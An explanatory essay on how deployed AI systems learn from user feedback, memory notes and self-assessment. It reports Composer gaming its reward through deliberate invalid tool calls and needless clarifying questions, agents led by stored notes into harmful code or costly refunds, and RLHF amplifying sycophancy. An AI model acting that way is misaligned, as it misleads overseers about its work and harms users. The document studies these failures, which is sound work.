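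Users' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Someone who closes a conversation may be satisfied or may have given up. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classes closing a conversation, copying an answer and starting again with a reworded prompt as implicit feedback, and notes that extracting a reliable signal from such actions takes a lot of analysis. Privacy is another obstacle, because conversations contain names, passwords and unpublished work, which are hard to remove from a model's weights after training.

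An update can also make the model worse for everyone at once. Test results apply only to the weights the developer tested, so every change requires new tests, which may miss the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. Infrequent releases at least give a developer time to look for problems.

### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening's team updates a model's weights from ordinary conversations, without ratings or a reward model. The method is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is the same model, but is also given the user's next message. It relies on the model often being able to correct its answer once the user has replied.

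In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The training program now runs the model over its original answer twice. In the first run the model sees only the question. In the second, the prompt also contains the complaint, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model writes nothing new in either run. It only calculates how probable each token of the original answer was, given the tokens before it. The change between the two runs is that token's advantage:

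A = ln p(token, with the follow-up) − ln p(token, without it)

In an example with invented numbers, the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88. The advantage is ln(0.88 / 0.80), or about +0.10, so training reinforces the word slightly. The complaint also lowers the probability of the comma from 0.50 to 0.05. The comma's advantage is ln(0.05 / 0.50), or about −2.30, so training penalises it heavily. The next time someone asks such a question, the model is less likely to continue past "YES", even though the prompt contains no complaint.

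A follow-up unrelated to the answer should barely change the probabilities. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks for an email to a teammate and then for 27 × 4, and the advantages are close to zero throughout. When the user instead asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Just" get large negative advantages.

The team took its training data from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. An earlier project had picked out about 20,000 that contained signs of feedback. The team dropped about 6,000 in which the user never replied, and the remaining 14,000 yielded about 50,000 answers with follow-ups. Because other models had written these answers, the calculation only approximates learning from a model's own mistakes. The table shows the scores of two Qwen models before and after training.

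| Test | What it measures | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | How often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | Mathematics and coding | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | Quality of creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
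| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

The larger model improved on every test. The smaller one improved most on AlpacaEval, which scores answers by a judge's preference, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. The choice of conversations also mattered. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7, and its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4.

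The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's over 85% of the time. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model's answers soon changed to match. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three preferences in succession and kept the earlier ones. This is encouraging evidence that the model can learn new preferences without forgetting old ones, but the three preferences were compatible with one another, and the results covered only those three.

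This kind of training reinforces whatever the user's follow-up message makes more probable. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong, and the model would accept this on rereading its answer, the update makes the error more likely in later conversations. The researchers warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish a helpful message from one meant to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They also show that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. That reward is closer to the user's satisfaction than to how well the advice turns out.

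### Retraining every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains Composer, a model it has already released, on users' behaviour several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, then tests the new version to check that it has not become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

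The whole process takes about five hours, so most of the feedback concerns the current version's behaviour. Learning from an older version's behaviour would be harder, and could reinforce a habit beyond the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the feedback is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of interactions.

Cursor reports that in its own A/B test, which gave different users different versions, Composer 1.5's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. An edit's survival is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up because the programmer has to work with the result, but an edit may also survive because nobody has looked at it again.

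Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking, or ways to raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty for failing a task if it had made one. Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

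In the second hack, which looked like prudence, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so asking let it avoid a penalty. The reward function never penalized it for continuing to ask, and the rate of edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Good programmers also ask questions when a request is ambiguous, and Cursor wants Composer to do the same. The important difference is whether Composer asks because the request is unclear or only to avoid a bad score, and one usually can't tell from the question alone. A rubric that rewards a model for admitting ignorance has the same weakness.

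Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when a model isn't helping. They claim that raising the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want, but in both hacks the reward didn't. Composer also receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon for the feedback to reflect how easy the code will be to maintain.

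### Which corrections should apply to everyone?

A change to the shared weights affects every user. That is appropriate when a user complains that the code crashes, but not when a user asks for explanations with kitchen analogies, which another user might find tiresome. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes SLIFT, a selective method that sorts feedback before training on it.

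The model first splits each message into separate points and compares each one with the original request. A point is a Fix if an answer must follow it to do everything the request required, such as the correction of a factual error or a reminder of a length limit. A Spec is an optional refinement that suits some circumstances, like the kitchen analogy. Points that are ambiguous, conflict with the task or start a new one count as Null, and the system learns nothing from them. In a set of real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the points Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. If it sorted them correctly, only about a fifth of the points should have changed the model's default behaviour.

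SLIFT then trains two adapters, the Generalist and the Specialist, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The Generalist learns from the Fix points by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. The Specialist reads a task and the Generalist's answer, and either leaves the answer alone or describes a missing refinement. If it describes one, the Generalist revises its answer once.

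Li's team tested this on MemoryBench, which Ai and colleagues designed to measure how well systems learn from accumulated feedback. SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.17 to 55.85, compared with 49.56 for self-distillation on whole messages and 51.88 for the Generalist alone. A second model, Ministral3-14B, rose from 49.81 to 53.22 with SLIFT but fell to 48.69 with whole-message self-distillation. When the researchers sent the Spec points through the Generalist as well, Ministral3-14B's SLIFT score dropped to 51.05. They also found that the Specialist needed examples of when to do nothing. Without them, the IFEval score of a version trained on real conversations fell from 69.71 to 57.63.

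The simulated users in MemoryBench are unusually helpful. Li and colleagues had another model check whether feedback was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. In the simulated data, 97.0% of tasks had feedback that met every condition, compared with 50.4% in the real conversations. When Ministral3-14B was trained on real users' data, the rate at which a reward model preferred its answers to the logged ones rose by only about one percentage point. The difference in feedback probably helps explain this small gain.

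The method also relies on the model to sort its own lessons, so the model can label a false correction as a Fix if it does not detect the error.

### Learning from what users keep

When users finish the work themselves, a developer can avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting comments. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for code completion, in which a model suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. The code completion product has over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each trigger an average of 273 requests a day.

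When the editor requests a suggestion, Echo records the code immediately before and after the cursor. The programmer may accept the suggestion, change it or type something else. Once the programmer moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, Echo treats the code now between the two recorded sections as the suggestion the model should have made. A larger model trims it to a length that someone could check in a few seconds. Further checks remove invalid code, passwords and malicious patterns. The engineers then fine-tune the completion model on these examples, including some with an empty answer so that the model also learns when to suggest nothing.

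The method resembles DAgger, except that Tencent's programmers correct the model while doing their own work instead of labeling situations for it as a separate task.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model's share of all the code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate did not come simply from limiting suggestions to those most likely to be accepted. Users outside Tencent accepted 37.55% of the new model's suggestions and 25.01% of those from a model trained on conventional data, so the benefit was not limited to the company's own programmers. The engineers kept revising how they extracted, filtered and balanced the examples, so the improvement reflects their work as well as the users' corrections.

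Programmers sometimes keep code they shouldn't. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick hack, left in place as a temporary compromise, and that Echo depends on users needing to produce something that works. A person who asks whether to put her redundancy payment into her brother's restaurant leaves no corrected version of the advice for a model to train on.

### Keeping lessons in notes

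Systems can learn without retraining by keeping notes on their past attempts. An early example is *Reflexion* (2023), in which a model receives a score or a pass/fail result, writes a short summary of what went wrong, and reads it before the next attempt. This improved results by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds in AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The gains were 20% on questions that require several steps of reasoning and up to 11% on Python programming. The models of the time were far weaker than today's and had more room to improve. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises such methods for building their notes around single interactions, so that no lasting knowledge accumulates.

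*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list that grows from one task to the next. Each entry contains a single strategy, concept or common mistake, with an identifier and counts of how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful. Copies of one model take three roles. The Generator attempts a task and flags entries that helped or misled it, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns those lessons into new or amended entries. An ordinary program merges these into the list, and near-duplicates are removed later.

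The researchers had good reason not to let a model rewrite the whole list, since a rewrite can make a system abruptly forget what it has learned, even when its weights never change. In a trial of an earlier method, in which the model rewrote all its notes after every task, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model achieved with no notes.

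Zhang and colleagues report average gains over competing methods of 10.6% on tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) and 8.6% on financial analysis. The agents could learn from signals such as whether their code ran, without being given correct answers. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has since claimed higher accuracy in training with 4.8 times fewer attempts, by letting the note-taking method evolve along with the notes.

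A growing list of notes eventually contains much that is irrelevant to the task at hand. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrieves only a few notes at a time. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description, and a longer account of the reasoning or decision it records. When a new task arrives, the system converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the past tasks with the most similar embeddings and adds their notes to the agent's instructions. After the agent attempts the task, an AI judge labels the attempt a success or a failure, and the system extracts new notes from it.

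The researchers tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as shops and forums. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping tasks, adding notes from failures to notes from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. An older method, which stored successful routines, did worse when the researchers added failures. The AI judge was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% all led to similar success rates.

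One series of notes began with a simple instruction to look for navigation links. Later notes advised the agent to recheck identifiers, then to use search filters so that nothing was missing, and finally to compare its findings with the requirements of the task. Johnson and colleagues describe checking one's results as part of metacognition, and this agent seems to have acquired some of that ability through experience. However, Ouyang and colleagues picked this series as an illustration, and the tasks had checkable answers.

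### How well do systems use such notes?

Ai and colleagues built MemoryBench from 11 datasets of general, legal and academic tasks. A language model simulated a user and criticised the systems' answers to one set of tasks, and the systems then attempted a different set. None of the three advanced memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) consistently did better than simple retrieval, which stores past conversations unchanged and looks up the ones most relevant to the new task. On tasks with short prompts and long answers, the model did best with no memory. Performance fluctuated widely as feedback accumulated. MemoryOS mostly took more than 17 seconds per case to process what it had received.

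The researchers think these systems struggle because they treat everything as a fact to be looked up. A system can look up that a user lives in Leeds, but a complaint that the last summary buried its main finding helps only if the system changes how it writes summaries. Agentic Context Engineering and ReasoningBank do store strategies, but the comparison did not include them.

The results were less favourable still when Li's team later ran the benchmark with a different simulated user. Qwen3-8B scored 49.17 with no memory, slightly less with simple retrieval, and between 43.01 and 47.46 with four memory systems. Real users give less usable feedback than simulated ones, so such systems may do even worse after release.

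### When the stored lesson is the wrong one

Notes can also make behaviour worse. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B distil strategies from three rounds of software repair into notes, then gave it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before it had any notes and 54.4% with the notes in its context, although its weights had not changed. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without considering whether it applies.

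A note can be harmful even when it accurately records what people rewarded. In a simulation of 100 rounds, a customer service agent's behaviour was steady until round 60, then suddenly deteriorated. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. It may well have been right that customers would rate refunds highly, but the ratings came only from customers, and the company had to pay for the refunds.

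The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request for which the most successful past action was wrong. In one, a medical assistant offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. Without the record, no model did so in any case. The researchers designed the records to mislead, so these figures show how readily a capable model will follow a bad precedent, but do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

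Telling the agents to use memories only for reference and decide independently helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and the average rate of harmful choices in the hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. An operator can also delete a bad note, but someone has to notice it first, and an operator who watched only the customer service agent's ratings would have had no reason to look for one.

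## Who should decide which experiences are worth learning from?

The customer service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds interpreted its ratings correctly, but those ratings should not have decided which refunds counted as successes. A judge, here, is whatever decides which attempts a system should learn from. The judge could be the true outcome of each attempt, the system's own assessment, or the reactions of the people it serves. The true outcome is the most accurate, but it often arrives late or never. The other two are available almost immediately, and recent experiments have run long enough to show how they go wrong.

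### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. David Silver helped build DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Most RLHF works this way. A system trained like this can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue, because trying that strategy gets a low score, however well it would have worked.

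"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity, and a language tutor's might be the pupil's exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, when they report a consequence they have experienced. For example, someone could eat a cake and say that it was tasty, whereas an expert who predicted this from the recipe would be prejudging it.

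The essay supports this with a thought experiment. A system that had learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and one that had learned from the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a system that only imitates current experts cannot do. Silver made a similar point in a talk reported by Physics World, saying that supplying a machine with existing human knowledge leaves open "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

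The historical support comes largely from games. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned partly from records of human play. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues presented in 2017, started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. The related program AlphaZero did the same in chess and Go, and Silver and Sutton credit it with new strategies that changed how people play both games. No human rater had to recognise a strange move as a good one, because the program learned from who won each game.

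Go suits this approach unusually well because its rules settle every result and a computer can play many games quickly. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, has a similar advantage. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more, with a proof-checking program to test them. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that the essay puts AlphaGo in an earlier "era of simulation" and starts the era of experience with AlphaProof in 2024. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing programs never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

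Most advice is hard to judge by its results. A woman who puts her redundancy payment into her brother's restaurant may eventually learn how it fared, but she will never see what would have happened had she kept the money. Earlier signals cover only part of what she cares about. Even exam results measure a language tutor's work imperfectly, since a tutor could raise them by drilling past papers and neglecting conversation.

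Silver and Sutton reply that people can help choose which consequences count. In their sketch, a neural network computes the reward from the system's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user says "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If she later reports that she is exhausted, her feedback adjusts the network so that steps count for less. The system therefore learns at two levels. It learns from day to day how to improve the measurements, and it gradually uses the user's satisfaction to correct which measurements it pursues. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

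This is a good way to choose which outcomes to measure, but it deals less well with delay. Value functions, which the essay suggests reviving, also have to learn from outcomes, and few people report back on how a restaurant investment turned out. The user's satisfaction also ultimately determines what the system measures, so a user who is easily flattered may steer it towards the wrong measurements. Silver and Sutton compare the process to the way people set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone games them, and they accept that it does not guarantee good results.

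### When a model marks its own work

A model can assess its own attempts immediately and at little cost. This helps only if the model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, as many people are with crossword clues. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a measurement, the generation-verification gap. The model answers each question many times and scores its own answers, and the researchers discard those with low scores. Then:

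gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, and keeps 30 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 45 it keeps, 30 are correct, or 67%. That is 27 percentage points higher than the accuracy of all 100, so the model can learn something by training on the answers it kept. If it had instead kept half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, the accuracy would still be 40%, and training on those answers would teach it nothing about which were right.

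Song and colleagues measured the gap for models of up to 72 billion parameters, using 128 answers per question. On mathematics, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one with nearly every checking method. With the more reliable methods, larger models closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score. On 3,610 factual questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size in the model family they tested, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. This is probably because a model that does not know a fact, such as a date, has little to check its guess against.

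On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering their own answers. This result is more surprising, because checking a completed grid is far easier than filling in an empty one. One 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from about 9% to 26%. The smaller models apparently couldn't reason well enough to check the grids reliably, so they didn't benefit from the task being easy to check in principle.

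The gap also shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds when models of any size were repeatedly trained on the answers they had approved. Their answers became less varied as well. Given many tries at a question, a trained model was less likely than before to find the right answer at least once, perhaps because it had discarded rare correct answers.

These models are now old, but later work with reinforcement learning has found a similar limit. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and treated its most common answer as correct. Answers that matched the majority earned a reward of 1, and others 0. On two sets of training problems, this worked about as well as training with the true answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on separate tests. On a third set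 of more than 17,000 problems, accuracy rose at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, and then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Giving the same answer in all 32 attempts earns the full reward, even if the answer is wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why the early gains do not last. The best policy for this reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), the same factor by which a reward for verified answers would raise the odds of the correct one. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% if the policy reached its optimum each time, though an actual training step covers only part of that distance. The factor is the same whether or not the answer is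 correct, so training strengthens whichever answer the model already favoured. This helps on problems where that answer is usually right and does harm elsewhere.

The researchers trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. In 22 cases, it became more certain of its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Across the full set of problems, they tried five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the overall probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers the probability. Rewarding average certainty led to repetition. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote consistently put an incorrect answer in the box reserved for the final result. Its scores on programming and general knowledge barely changed, so testing those skills would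 not have revealed the problem.

Self-reward is safer when a model trains on few problems. He and colleagues found that training remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but not with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also reports that the damage grows with the size of the training set. When He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, training on them still improved its results on other tests. The team suspects that training on so few problems sharpens the model's habits without shifting its overall behaviour.

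Their results were better when the model had something definite to check. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that was already good at following instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% by learning from its own checks. Other methods use a tool, so the judgment comes partly from outside the model. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes one that runs code to verify answers and gives the verified ones more weight in a vote, so that a correct answer can win even when a wrong one is more common.

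Shafayat's team offered a simpler remedy, stopping training before the decline, but they needed a small set of problems with known correct answers to tell when to stop. Someone training an adviser this way would have no such set for questions like the one about the restaurant. If the model answered "invest" in 30 of 32 attempts, that would show only that its opinion was consistent.

### A year in the life of a shopping assistant

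Experiments with people as judges usually cover a few rounds of learning, which may be too few for small errors to build up. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed models for much longer, in 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Most took place in WebShop, an imitation online shop with 1,000 products. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, or 1.7 billion in some later tests, small enough to run on a user's device.

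On each day of a life, the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted in words after each one. A judge decided which attempts were worth learning from. At night, a training program adjusted a small adapter to make the model more likely to repeat those attempts, mixing in lessons from recent nights. In the morning, the model usually sat an exam of 50 shopping tasks that it never practised, scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched the requests. Then the next day began with the new adapter.

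Kongsilp compared five judges, along with lives in which the model never learned. The table gives the exam score on day 14, averaged over four or five lives for each judge. The separate reader's score comes from a second experiment with the same kind of user.

| Judge | What the judge sees | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulated user chose, with no possibility of misreading the words | 41.6 |
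| Separate reader, first version | The request, the user's next move and the user's words, but not the model's work | 39.7 |
| The model alone | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model with the user's words | Its own steps and purchase, and the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| No learning | Nothing | 14.2 |

Models judged by the true outcome improved from a score of about 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged themselves learned nearly as fast at first, reaching an average of 55 by day 7, but all of them had declined by day 14. Scores also fell when models used the user's words to judge themselves. Five of these models ran for a full year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, had returned to its starting level by day 14 and finished at 5, with three of the five at zero. The one model judged by the true outcome for a full year finished at 61. Kongsilp also tried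 four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, but scores declined with all of them.

The successful models mainly learned the simple skill of completing a purchase before running out of steps. Before training, they bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps while still browsing. After two weeks of training with the true outcome as judge, they bought something in 99%. The quality of a typical purchase hardly changed and was, if anything, slightly lower. The choice of judge might have a different effect on a more subtle skill.

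Second tries may also explain some of the differences in the table. When any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model could try again, and a successful second try became extra training material. With so few lives, the self-judging models did not finish reliably above those that never learned.

### Politeness as a false lesson

The separate reader, which Kongsilp proposed, is a second small model that never changes during a life, so the learner can't alter how its work is judged. It reads only the user's reaction and classes it as approval, disapproval or unclear. If the user approves, the attempt becomes a lesson. The learner learns nothing from an unclear reaction. The first version produced at most seven lessons per life in two weeks, but a few correct lessons were enough to teach the basic routine of the shop, and four of its five lives reached scores between 34 and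 59.

The simulated user in that first test gave one fixed kind of reply for each result and sometimes said nothing. Kongsilp then wrote a more realistic user, who might complain, reply vaguely, or give up politely, and trained a second version of the reader on labels from a much larger model. Two of the five lives did well, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered. In one of those three, a shopper asked for men's loafers under $60 and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave this reaction the top score.

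A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On recorded reactions, the share of polite complaints and give-ups that the reader classified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%. The test was not independent of the failure the new version was meant to fix, because that version's labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's farewell.

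On day 14, four of the five lives with the third reader stood between 53 and 60, close to the 63 that the true outcome produced. The fifth learned from one polite give-up on its first night and fell to zero. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, no better than models that judged themselves, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was the judge. Scarcity may not fully explain the decline, because the first reader's lives held their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. Kongsilp does not know the cause and suggests testing a life that gets two correct lessons a day.

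Lives with a larger share of failures among their lessons over the first two weeks tended to end with lower scores. Across 97 lives the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because a model that has stopped buying things can only produce failures to learn from. Among the self-judging lives, the relationship was weak. The first night gives better evidence, since every life started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives with a separate reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that one never learned anything.

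### When the customer cannot see the result

The simulated shoppers always knew whether they had got what they asked for. Kongsilp removed this advantage in a final experiment based on τ²-bench, a test in which a model works in customer service and changes bookings or orders in a database. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could see the conversation but not the database.

In one conversation, a customer asked the model to cancel all of their upcoming flights. The model did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The reader correctly classed this as approval, since the customer believed the job was done. Of the conversations that became lessons, 80% were failures the customer had accepted with thanks. The larger models' success rate across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. A better reader could not have prevented this, because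 the customers' words did not show whether the task had been done.

Learning from the true outcome had problems here too. The larger models' overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%, even though every lesson was correct. They improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which they were tested on but never practised. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline conversations, where they succeeded most often, so learning only from successes may have narrowed their skills. The result is tentative because there were three lives per condition and no comparison with a model that never learned. The difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically reliable either, though the gap was large on airline tasks, where the models that learned from customers fell from 25% to 2%.

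All of this comes from one author's work with very small models and simulated people, most of whom the author designed. A larger model may judge itself better, and real customers may be more or less polite than the simulated ones. But the problem in the customer service test does not depend on model size, because people can be sincerely grateful for wrong answers, just as a patient can thank a doctor for the wrong prescription.

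Kongsilp suggests watching what people do as well as what they say. For example, a shopper who politely gives up still buys nothing, and a passenger whose flights were never cancelled will eventually have to contact the airline again. Cursor uses the same idea when it rewards edits that programmers keep. These signals are closer to the true outcome but, like that outcome, they arrive with some delay.

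### Mistaken and hostile feedback

Users can give wrong feedback out of politeness or ignorance, and a system with many users will also meet carelessness, false beliefs and malice. The usual first defence is to learn only from reactions that pass a confidence threshold and abstain on the rest, as the third reader did. Kongsilp set the readers' thresholds so that they would mistake no more than about 3% of unfavourable reactions for approval. The effect of this limit depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a beginner succeeds in 4 of its 30 tasks on the first day. A reader that accepts half of the successes and 3% of the 26 failures will collect, on average, two good lessons and 0.8 bad ones, so more than a quarter of the lessons will be failures. The same reader would do much less harm to a model that usually succeeds.

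Thresholds can also become less reliable when the tasks change. Kongsilp retrained the second reader nine times, leaving out one type of task each time, and then tested it on the missing type. It mistook between 0.5% and 8.1% of unfavourable reactions for approval, with the highest rate for booking and ordering. A larger reader would not easily solve this, because the 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the training labels mistook about half of the sarcastic reactions for approval, although it had written them.

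When a developer combines feedback from many people, careless mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 75% of users really prefer answer A to answer B, and one in ten presses the wrong button at random. The recorded preference for A falls to 70%. A reward model would underestimate the difference between the answers but still rank them correctly, as long as fewer than half of the choices were errors.

Hostile users' errors are systematic rather than random. If a group always votes for B, the recorded preference for A drops to 50% once the group makes up a third of the voters, and any larger group reverses the ranking. On an obscure subject that few people ask about, a handful of accounts might be enough. A confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because someone who wants to mislead the system can give clear verdicts. Honest users can have the same effect when they share an error, for instance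 when a persuasive answer misleads most of its raters.

Developers can limit how much any one account contributes, look for groups of accounts that vote together, and give more weight to users who have been right on questions with known answers. They can also hold back a new version until it passes tests that users cannot influence. When a program can check the result, developers can ignore a user who insists that broken code works. When no such check is possible, these filters have to rely largely on agreement with other users or with what the developer already believes. The first patient to report an unknown side effect has neither, so a filter strict enough to stop a saboteur may also discard that patient's report.

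## What happens when a system learns to win approval?

Training on feedback can go wrong even when every user is honest and the developer's goal is good, because a system can often win more approval without giving better answers. The most familiar result is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic chatbot may accept a false claim, overpraise a business plan, or assure someone who has treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong.

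### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters compare two replies to the woman who is thinking of putting her redundancy payment into her brother's restaurant. One praises her loyalty and tells her to go ahead, and the other warns that she could lose the money. If 60% of the raters prefer the flattering reply, the odds in its favor are 1.5 to 1, and a reward model that fits these choices will score it higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

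RLHF multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by the exponential of that gap divided by the penalty weight. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. With a weight of 1, a model that used to give the two replies equally often would flatter her 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences. With a weight of 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so she would get the warning less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of the raters preferred it. A developer who skips this training and instead samples four replies and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a similar result. All four will be warnings only one time in 16, so the flattering reply is chosen about 94% of the time.

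In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general condition under which training increases sycophancy. When the penalty is heavy, only average scores matter, so replies that agree with users' false beliefs become more common if they score higher on average than replies that correct them. With a lighter penalty, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. For example, suppose every honest reply scores 1, while 99 in 100 flattering replies score 0 and the other scores 3. Starting from an even mix of honest and flattering replies, a penalty weight of 1 reduces flattery to about 30%, but a weight of 0.25 raises it to about 97%, even though flattering replies score much lower on average.

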